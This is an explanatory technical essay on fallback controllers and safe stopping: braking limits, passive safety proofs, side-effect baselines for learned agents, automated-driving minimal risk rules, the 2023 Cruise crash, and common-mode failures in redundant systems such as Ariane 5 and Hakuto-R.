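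The claim about stopping still holds if the model failed because the engine is weaker than expected, but not if the model's friction value was wrong. After a friction alarm, the engineer needs a new lower limit on μ. Any braking, cornering or acceleration that uses the tires' grip without a skid provides evidence for one. If the car has just braked at 1 m/s² without slipping, μ is at least about 0.1 on that stretch of road, which supports a stopping distance of 113 m. A harder test might show that the tires grip better, but a sharp turn could start a skid, and braking hard would already be the stop that the engineer wanted to guarantee. To be sure of stopping within 40 m at μ = 0.1, the car would have to be traveling at no more than 8.9 m/s when the alarm comes.

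In the black-ice simulation from *Policy Library CBF*, described earlier, the four safety filters that could only brake failed in 62% to 78% of trials at 10 m/s. In a separate test with six fixed obstacle layouts, they passed only at speeds up to 2.5 or 2.75 m/s.

### Inevitable collision states

Suppose the car is 20 m from a wall that blocks the whole road. At μ = 0.8 it can stop, but at μ = 0.3 nothing it does will prevent a crash. Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* introduced the title term for a state like this, from which every trajectory eventually leads to a collision. No fallback's recoverable set can contain such a state.

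Whether a state is an inevitable collision state depends on the dynamics of both the robot and the obstacles, so the same position and speed can make a collision inevitable on snow but not on asphalt. The measurement that reveals the ice may therefore also show that the car can no longer avoid the crash. According to the textbook section *The region of inevitable collision*, at low speeds these states are approximately the ones already in collision, but the region they form grows dramatically as speed increases. This is consistent with the braking formula, in which doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance.

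Moving obstacles make the set much harder to compute, because a collision may be far in the future and depend on what other people do. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* says most earlier approximations are either too conservative or lack a proper guarantee. Its own method could guarantee safety forever in only two special cases.

### Passive safety

Because a robot can't prevent every collision with things that move, roboticists often settle for passive safety, the promise that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved this property with KeYmaera, a predecessor of the prover that Fulton and Platzer used. In their basic model, the robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance from every obstacle is greater than

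v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V)).

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking deceleration, A its maximum acceleration, V the obstacles' top speed and ε the longest time between control decisions. The term v²/(2b) is the robot's braking distance, and V·v/b is how far an obstacle can approach while the robot brakes. The remaining term covers one control period of full acceleration before braking starts. If the condition fails, the robot brakes along the path it has already checked.

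For a robot with speed v = 1 m/s, braking b = 2 m/s², maximum acceleration A = 1 m/s² and control cycle ε = 0.1 s, among people who walk at up to 1.5 m/s, the required distance is 1.38 m. The proof holds however the people move within that speed limit. If everything that moves is passively safe, there are no collisions.

A version of the theorem covers slippery ground by allowing for brakes that may deliver only a fraction of their normal force. If that fraction can be as low as one half, the distance in this example rises to 2.51 m. However, the engineer has to know the worst fraction in advance. A robot that has kept only 1.38 m away when its brakes weaken has no guarantee.

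Mitsch and colleagues warn that a passively safe robot can still cause a collision by stopping where an approaching vehicle cannot avoid it. They therefore also proved passive friendly safety, under which the robot leaves others enough room to stop. This adds V²/(2b₀) + τV to the distance the robot must keep, where b₀ is an obstacle's minimum braking capability and τ is its longest reaction time. If the people in the example react within half a second and can slow down at 1.5 m/s², the robot has to keep 2.88 m away. The theorem guarantees only that they can stop in time, so someone looking at a phone may still walk into the robot.

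Passive safety can also make things worse by forcing the robot to stop when an obstacle is close behind it and the robot could have driven away. Mitsch and colleagues avoid this with another variant, in which the robot is responsible only for the area it can see and must be able to stop within that area.

### A bad place to stop

*Policy Library CBF* includes a simulated hospital in which stretchers fill the width of a corridor and move at 3.0 m/s. A delivery robot that stops in the corridor stays in their path. Its top speed is 2.85 m/s, so a stretcher starting 15 m behind it would catch it after 100 seconds. The robot has to enter a side room and wait for the stretchers to pass.

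The robot reached its goal in 86 of 100 test cases when its library included maneuvers for entering nearby rooms. Filters that could only retrace the robot's route succeeded in at most 14. Two other methods also had several maneuvers available, including ones for entering the rooms, but they chose whichever required the smallest immediate change to the robot's command, and they succeeded in at most one case. They tended to continue along the corridor until there was too little time to leave it.

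### Machines that cannot stay at rest

A lift or a vertical machine axis can stop easily, but when the power goes off, gravity pulls the load down. The motor can hold the load only while it and its electronics work. Werner and colleagues therefore call for a mechanical brake wherever people can reach under the load. Springs press the brake closed, and electricity, compressed air or hydraulic pressure holds it open, so a power failure applies it. This fallback doesn't need the motor's model, but someone has to know the heaviest load the brake must hold.

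An airplane cannot safely stop in the air, because its wings need airspeed to produce lift. A pilot who loses all engines has to keep flying until the airplane reaches somewhere to land. A drone can hover, but as *Policy Library CBF* notes, hovering can be unsafe when obstacles approach from ahead and behind.

A walking robot in the middle of a step is already falling toward its next foothold. In the simplest model, the body is a mass at a constant height h above a foot that acts as a point. A quantity ξ, defined as the body's position plus its speed divided by ω, then follows

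dξ/dt = ω·(ξ − p), with ω = √(g/h),

where p is the position of the foot. This is an unstable plant like the scalar example, with ω in place of a. To come to rest, the robot has to put its foot exactly at ξ. If its body is 1 m high and moving at 1 m/s, that point is 32 cm ahead of the body. If the robot freezes its joints instead, it falls over. So the robot can stop only by taking another step, and it needs a model to place that step.

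A nuclear reactor remains dangerous after shutdown because the radioactive products of fission continue to release heat. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but this decay heat is about 6% of full power just after shutdown, about 1% after an hour and nearly half a percent after a day. For a reactor that normally produces 3,000 MW of heat, half a percent is 15 MW, enough to boil away more than 6 kg of water every second. In March 2011, the operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down as designed after an earthquake. A tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three reactor cores melted. A reactor's fallback therefore has to keep removing heat long after shutdown.

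In some systems, the harmful process continues after the control input drops to zero. The artificial pancreas described earlier can turn off its pump but can't remove insulin already in the body. On Flight 888T, the stabilizer stayed where the automatic trim had left it, which helped prevent the captain from recovering the aircraft.

### Inaction as a baseline for learned agents

Researchers who want learned agents to avoid side effects have also had to define "doing nothing." An agent trained to carry a box across a room may break a vase if doing so doesn't lower its score. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize the agent according to how the current state differs from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

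One possible baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on. Krakovna and colleagues instead use a "noop" action, which has the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. *Low impact agency* (2023) gives an empty string as an example of such an action. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. The two baselines can therefore differ, for example when a robot that has been switched off still blocks a corridor.

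If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing (the noop) leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues observe that if the agent's penalty is measured against this baseline, it would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. The baseline can instead assume that the agent did nothing from the start, rather than only at the latest step, but Lindner and colleagues note that this doesn't help if the agent took over a car that was already moving. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) adds that the step-by-step baseline may encourage agents to do nothing in the situations where safety requires them to act.

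Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline for the car, but say that such a baseline is hard to define independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues consider using a policy that experts know to be safe, and regard the design of safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem. Either baseline would be a fallback controller with its own assumptions about the dynamics. Even the noop baseline requires a model to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment for this in their experiments.

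### When stopping is a sound fallback

Stopping is sound if the evidence has not refuted any of the following claims and they cover the state in which the stop begins:

- The available inputs can bring the machine to rest under all the dynamics that the engineer still considers possible.
- The clear distance ahead is longer than the stopping distance with the weakest braking still considered possible, including the distance covered during delays.
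- Whatever holds the machine at rest, such as friction on level ground or a spring-loaded brake, doesn't depend on the part that failed.
- The machine can remain where it stops until help arrives, and others can avoid it. (Driving standards have their own rules about where an automated car may stop.)

A warehouse robot that moves at 1 m/s on a level floor can meet all four conditions after the model of its gripper has failed. The car on ice, moving at 15 m/s and 40 m from an obstacle, fails the distance condition. If there is no way around the obstacle, braking is still its best option. The car would then hit the obstacle with 65% of its original kinetic energy, so the engineer could claim only that braking reduces that energy by 35%.

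## Minimal risk conditions in automated driving

When an automated car can't finish its trip, driving standards require it to reach a "minimal risk condition", which is nearly always a stop. The standards are fairly clear about when the fallback must begin, but much less clear about where the car may stop and what information it needs to get there.

### The maneuver and the condition

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a document by the engineering society SAE International. It defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that can do all the driving, at least under certain conditions. Those conditions, such as particular roads and weather, make up the system's operational design domain. A fallback must begin if a failure affects the driving or the car leaves this domain.

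Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, quote J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the system may bring the vehicle "in order to reduce the risk of a crash" when the trip "cannot or should not be continued." Under this definition, the stop must be intended to reduce risk but doesn't have to be safe. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that J3016 states that safety is outside its scope.

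A minimal risk maneuver is the driving that brings a vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, describes it as a maneuver that aims to minimize risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle safely. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), the maneuver also comes before the stopped condition.

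The maneuver and the condition it ends in can go wrong separately. A car may brake so hard that a truck hits it from behind, or drive carefully to a stop on a railway crossing. Brettin and colleagues argue that a car that brakes without analyzing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk maneuver, even if it happens to end in a minimal risk condition. They also distinguish this condition from a safe state, in which the risk is reasonable; the least risky option available to a car may still be too risky.

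J3016 doesn't cover some of the hardest cases. For example, if a remote driver loses the connection to a vehicle, the vehicle might stop in its lane. J3016 calls this a "failure mitigation strategy," distinguishes it from reaching a minimal risk condition, and sets no requirements for it.

The rules also differ on how a car may resume driving after a stop. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, report that the EU rule allows it once the system's self-checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard on minimal risk maneuvers, always requires human interaction. Human involvement matters most when a dynamics model has failed, because a self-check that relies on the same model may miss the fault. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for a car whose fault remains, or for one that has only partly failed, such as by losing its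 backup power supply.

### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

UN Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, prescribes a fallback maneuver. The system first signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the maneuver begins no earlier than ten seconds after the signal, though a severe failure can trigger it immediately. In the regulation's original form, the car then slows in its lane, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², until it stops or the driver takes over.

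On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two broader texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, still calls it a draft, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. The global technical regulation depends on national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice by the US road safety agency,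 each party is expected to start incorporating all or part of such a regulation, or to explain in writing why it can't.

Both texts use the term "mitigated risk condition." The website GlobalAutoRegs, which summarizes the working documents, reports that in May 2026 the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table of each text. The new phrase sets a weaker standard than "minimal" seemed to. Suppose a faulty car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing if it continues, 1 in 5,000 if it stops in its lane and 1 in 50,000 if it stops on the shoulder. Both stops mitigate the risk, but only the one on the shoulder minimizes it. To show that the risk was minimal, a manufacturer would need to compare every option open to the car.

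The new phrase, "mitigated risk condition," also names the result instead of the maneuver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes proposed official guidance. Under that proposal, the rules determine when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The car is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and possibly the hazard lights. The proposal's examples of end states are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

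The duty to fall back depends on whether the system relies on a person. Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a page by a company that sells vehicle security software, explains that an "ADSF-1" feature needs a user who can take over and an "ADSF-2" feature does not. If that user is missing or doesn't respond, the ADSF-1 feature must bring the car to a mitigated risk condition by itself. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed guidance clarifying that, after leaving the operational design domain, both kinds must aim for a stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

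Manufacturers must describe how each feature responds to failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the final changes to the global regulation, lists options including fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems and removing some automated functions. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the new rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring of cars in service.

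That monitoring has a gap concerning where cars stop. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), the text doesn't require a manufacturer to report that a car reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, and it doesn't define an unsafe place. In July 2026, the working group removed provisions about the chosen stop location from its draft guidance. It postponed deciding what to do when that location may have contributed to a collision, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Canada has since proposed requiring the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it. The United Kingdom has listed the definition of "mitigated risk condition" among its open questions.

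### What each stop assumes

The resting places in the UN guidance require quite different things from a faulty car:

| Where the car stops | What it must still be able to do | What it must still know | Main danger afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brake and stay in the lane | Where the lane is and how close the traffic behind is | Other vehicles hit it or can't get past |
| On the shoulder | Brake and steer at the same time | Also whether the shoulder is clear and who is alongside | Fast traffic passes close by |
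| In a parking spot off the highway | Drive almost normally for several minutes | Nearly everything it needs for an ordinary trip | Usually little |

Safer stopping places are farther away, and the car needs stronger assumptions to reach them. As with nested assumptions, a car that has lost confidence in its model may have to rule out the parking spot, then the shoulder, and stop in its lane. Unlike in the earlier examples of speed limits and margins, the weakest assumption here leads to the least safe stopping place.

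Even a stop in the lane depends on grip, and on the packed snow in the earlier braking example, the tires can provide only about 2.9 m/s². A shoulder stop is harder because steering uses the same grip. If the car on snow brakes at 2.5 m/s², only about 1.5 m/s² is left for moving sideways. The regulation's 4 m/s² caps the braking the system should aim for, but the road may not provide enough grip to reach it.

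The ceiling on braking makes sense because of the traffic behind. Suppose two cars travel at 14 m/s, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². If the car in front also brakes at 4 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of 21 meters to avoid a collision. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the driver behind needs 33 meters. Brettin and colleagues describe earlier simulations of a remotely driven car that lost its connection and braked in a straight line on a city street. They varied the braking and the reaction time of the vehicle behind, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe.

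GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of an amendment to the global regulation, shows that the 4 m/s² figure remains in a table on fallback. The summaries include no corresponding figure for how much a faulty car must still be able to sense.

### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then started to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. The engineering firm Exponent analyzed the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their findings into one timeline. Because Cruise commissioned the investigation and parts of Exponent's report are redacted, Koopman recommends reading both reports as the account most favorable to Cruise.

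The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan had started side by side from a red light. The pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the intersection, against the signal. Times are in seconds from the robotaxi's impact:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph and accelerating |
| −5.3 | The pedestrian leaves the robotaxi's lane, with the robotaxi now at about 13.5 mph |
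| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic makes the pedestrian stop in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses continuous track of the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead. The robotaxi is at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's computer commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
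| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because the pedestrian's body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which gradually slows the car |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, after dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

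Exponent found that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided the collision, even allowing for delays in the brakes. Stopping within 21.5 feet from 18.4 mph takes about 5.2 m/s² if the brakes act at once, and dry asphalt allows nearly 8. The brakes and tires were therefore adequate, but the robotaxi had lost track of a person whom another car had just hit a few feet away. When it did brake, it was reacting to an unidentified object in its path.

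The robotaxi first came to a stop that would count under J3016 as a stable, stopped condition, but it lasted only a twentieth of a second. The car was in a traffic lane, and its software treated pulling over as the appropriate response to a side impact. That response depended on the assumption that nobody was under the car, which data from several sensors contradicted. One side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

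The pullover ended when the software detected a mismatch between the car's commands and its motion. The front wheel was spinning at perhaps 20 mph while the car was moving at less than 8. The software never identified the cause, but the mismatch triggered the degraded mode, without which the robotaxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. Detecting that the dynamics model no longer fitted prevented worse injuries, although the detection came about four seconds after the pullover had begun.

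### Why the pullover failed

Koopman's main criticism is that the robotaxi moved at all after the collision. It had just hit something that its software treated as a possible vulnerable road user, so Koopman argues that it should have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. Exponent's report acknowledges that an alert human driver would not have continued without investigating.

The remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the robotaxi had already begun to pull over. They later reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the hood. If the robotaxi had waited a few seconds longer at its first stop, someone would have had the chance to keep it there. When emergency responders arrived, they asked the remote staff to keep the robotaxi in place so that they could free the pedestrian.

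Exponent found no failed hardware or software, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would have detected nothing. The problem was what the designers had expected the system to recognize. The lidar sensors detected objects poorly close to the car's body, which contributed to the system misclassifying the impact, and a mapping error contributed to its decision to pull over. Koopman expects any such system to encounter mapping errors and wants the fallback to handle them.

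Koopman concludes that a minimal risk condition is "at best, a relative statement" and that a car should know where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. This requirement is demanding after a collision, when sensors may be blocked or damaged, and a car that can't meet it has to remain stopped.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, partly because the company had not clearly disclosed the dragging. On November 2, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would stay where they were after a collision of this kind.

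### Cars that stop and stay stopped

Before the crash, city officials had complained that Cruise's stationary cars were blocking streets and getting in the way of emergency responders. In August 2023, a line of them came to a standstill in the North Beach neighborhood. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged designers to make the cars clear the road quickly. If so, it contributed to a fallback that was more dangerous than staying stopped.

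Waymo had a similar problem on a larger scale on December 20, 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco and some of its robotaxis stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes. Waymo explained afterward that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers were delayed, which added to the congestion.

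A single car waiting for advice at a dark intersection is a nuisance, but many cars doing so during an emergency can block the streets that fire engines need. The risk of a stop therefore depends on how many other cars stop for the same reason, which neither J3016's definition nor the examples in the UN guidance account for. A car that asks for help also needs someone who is free to give it. Kröger and Brettin warn that one operator may have to look after several vehicles with incomplete data and little warning, and they consider errors likely.

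*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways from November 11, 2026, after four of them failed to stop. Three had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The company then paused freeway rides in all its markets, its second such halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

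A duty to fall back helps little if the car doesn't detect that it has reached a situation it can't handle. The DMV's order barred Waymo's cars from freeways instead of prescribing a better maneuver for such cases. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

NHTSA is taking comments until July 2027 on new voluntary federal guidance, which may include chapters on work zones, remote assistance, emergency responders and behavior after a crash.

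### Prescribing a stop or an outcome

A regulator can require a specific maneuver, as Regulation 157 does, or a result, as the newer UN texts mostly do.

The argument for a specific stop is that it requires little of a system that may be badly broken. The car doesn't have to use sensors and software that are already in doubt to compare the dangers of several resting places. An inspector can also check on a test track whether the car brakes in its lane at no more than 4 m/s². The Cruise crash supports this argument. The pullover was an attempt to reach a better place, and a fixed rule to stay put after any collision until a person had checked would have prevented the dragging.

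But the same rule would leave a car in the fast lane of a freeway after a light bump. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for starting a minimal risk maneuver, including flash ice, a failed power supply, a lost radio link and interference by passengers. A car that has lost only its radio link may be able to drive to a parking spot, so stopping it in traffic would add an unnecessary danger. On flash ice, steering for the shoulder could start a skid. No single maneuver suits both cars, but a rule that specifies the outcome lets manufacturers choose the right maneuver for each.

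Under an outcome rule, it is hard to prove that the car will choose correctly. A manufacturer can document how the car chooses, and regulators can look for bad choices in reports from the road, but with unsafe stopping places exempt from reporting, regulators would miss some of the most useful evidence. An outcome rule also gives the least assurance when the car's model of itself or its surroundings has just proved wrong, which is the situation that matters most here.

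The two approaches can work together if the regulation makes a simple stop the default and allows a more ambitious maneuver only when the car has current evidence for the assumptions behind it. After a collision, that evidence would have to include a check for people under and around the car. The default stop still has to be acceptable wherever the car drives, and it may not be in a tunnel or on a freeway without a shoulder.

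Brettin and colleagues propose limiting where an automated car may go. In their example, the car reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain, and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can't steer the car, and its own system was never designed for the site. They propose a separate system solely for the minimal risk maneuver, and would let the operator drive only where that system can bring the car to an adequate stop without the operator's help.

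## Failures shared by the primary controller and its fallback

A separate system for emergency stops, like the one that Brettin and colleagues propose, helps only if it still works when the main system has failed. The two systems may share a sensor, a power supply or an estimate of the road's grip. When a single cause makes both the primary controller and its fallback fail, the failure is called a common-mode failure.

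### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose each controller fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act. If the failures are independent, both controllers fail on the same demand once in a million. But if a tenth of each controller's failures come from causes they share, those causes alone defeat both once in 10,000 demands. In general, if p is each controller's failure probability and β is the shared fraction, both fail with probability

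β·p + (1 − β)²·p².

If each controller fails with probability p = 0.001 and 1% of those failures are shared, a joint failure is 11 times as likely as it would be if the controllers failed independently. If 10% are shared, the fallback fails one time in ten when the primary has failed, although it fails only one time in 1,000 overall. Eliminating every unshared failure would then reduce the probability of a joint failure by less than 1%.

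The gap can be much wider after a model has been invalidated, because the system then uses the fallback mainly in the conditions that broke the model. Suppose a car meets ice on 0.1% of its demands:

| | Dry road | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| The data refute the primary's model | 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 10 |
| The braking fallback fails | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |

Within either surface, the two events are independent. Engineers who trigger the fallback at random moments will see it fail in 0.06% of their tests. But 90% of the alarms occur on ice, so the fallback fails 45% of the time after an alarm.

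### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Copies of a program share its design errors, so in N-version programming several teams write the program separately from one specification. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. Predictions of its reliability often assume that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

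Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote 27 programs and had instructions not to discuss them with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out errors the programs shared. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

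Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The common errors found in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so the students' shared classes don't explain this. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these.

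Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the programming process had been casual and the testing inadequate. They expected a rigorous process to remove most of the faults. In a UCLA study with six programs, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that programs can fail together without having identical faults. Many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested whether failures were independent, and its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy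 as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected independence, and one of the critics took part in it. The programmers in these university experiments were students, so the results may not carry over to professional teams.

Writing several versions still made failures much rarer. According to the reply, an average program failed in about 700 of the million cases, and an average majority vote among three programs failed in about 40. The vote would have failed in about one case if the programs had failed independently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) adds that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average benefit is a poor guide to the benefit in a particular system.

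### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that keeping the teams apart isn't enough. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two isolated teams both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

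If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be (E[θ])². The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail. In a small example by Littlewood and colleagues, a program fails on 0.58% of demands, but if one program has failed on a demand, the probability that another also fails on it is about 64%.

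Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The probability that both programs fail becomes

E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two fail together less often than independent programs would.

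Because of this result, the fallback that is more reliable on average can be the worse choice. In the road example, suppose a different fallback, designed for ice, fails once in 1,000 demands on dry roads and once in 10,000 on ice. It fails in 0.1% of random tests, compared with 0.06% for the original, but after an alarm it fails only about 0.02% of the time, compared with 45% for the original.

Engineers can rarely measure the covariance well enough to rely on it. To show with 99% confidence that the controllers fail together at most once in a million demands, they would need about 4.6 million demands without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

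Keeping teams apart also has a safety drawback. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written versions of the 777's software because separate development would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so easy to produce that people are again experimenting with writing many programs to one specification. If the same model writes all of them, they may well tend to fail on the same inputs.

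### Two identical units on Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 3,700 meters, roughly 40 seconds into its flight sequence, according to the European Space Agency notice *Ariane 501* (1996). The rocket measured its attitude and motion with two inertial reference units, which the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) describes as identical in hardware and software. One was active and the other was on hot standby, ready to take over immediately. Their software was almost the same as on the older Ariane 4.

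Part of this software aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running in flight. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number had stayed small enough, and the programmers had left the conversion unprotected. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, and the number exceeded that limit. The standby unit shut down first and the active unit followed one data cycle later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to and steered the rocket using diagnostic data from the failed active unit.

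The 16-bit limit was in effect an uncertainty set for the rocket's motion, and both units relied on it. The rule that a unit should shut down after an internal error made sense for random hardware faults, which seldom affect two units at once. But the two units shared a design error, so the rule turned a fault in an unneeded function into a complete loss of guidance. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists two remedies: switching off functions that the flight doesn't need, and not allowing any sensor to stop sending its best available data.

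### A correct reading that the software rejected

Hakuto-R, a lunar lander operated by the Japanese company ispace, crashed in April 2023 after a safeguard against faulty readings discarded correct ones. During the descent, the lander passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, and the measured altitude rose sharply. The software rejected any reading that differed too much from its own estimate of the altitude. ispace concluded that the software had wrongly classified the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the altitude measurements from then on. When the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander had slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned for touchdown, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

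The filter tested for a mismatch, as an invalidation test does, but its designers had decided that any large mismatch meant a faulty sensor. This is the attribution problem: one can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the wrong assumption was about the dynamics, the sensor, the actuator or, as here, the terrain.

The scalar plant dx/dt = a·x + u shows how hard these can be to separate. Suppose a controller assumes a = 0.5 and applies u = −0.4 at x = 0.8. The drift and the input should cancel, but the sensor that measures dx/dt reads 0.4. At least three explanations fit this reading exactly:

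| Explanation | Reading if u changes to −1 | Result of full opposing input |
|---|---|---|
| a is really 1 | −0.2 | The state returns to zero |
| The actuator is dead | 0.4 | The state passes 2.5 after about 2.3 time units |
| The sensor reads 0.4 too high | −0.2 | The state returns to zero |

Changing the input reveals a dead actuator, but at x = 0.8 no input can distinguish a wrong value of *a* from a faulty sensor. The two faults produce different readings only once the state has moved. For example, at x = 0.4 with zero input, the sensor would read 0.4 if *a* is 1 and 0.6 if the sensor is faulty.

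The controller doesn't have to wait for this answer, because full opposing input is the best action under all three explanations. The lander's choice was harder, because following a broken altitude sensor could mean hitting the ground at speed, while following a wrong estimate meant running out of fuel far above the ground. But the software could have kept monitoring the rejected readings. A broken sensor would be unlikely to keep reporting a plausible rate of descent.

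### When the measurements are corrupted

Extra sensors help with attribution as long as few enough of them are wrong. If three thermometers read 5, 5 and 9 degrees and at most one is wrong, the temperature is 5. If two may be wrong, it could be 9. On XL Airways Flight 888T, two frozen sensors outvoted the one that worked. To tolerate q wrong sensors, a system needs at least 2q + 1 sensors measuring the same quantity.

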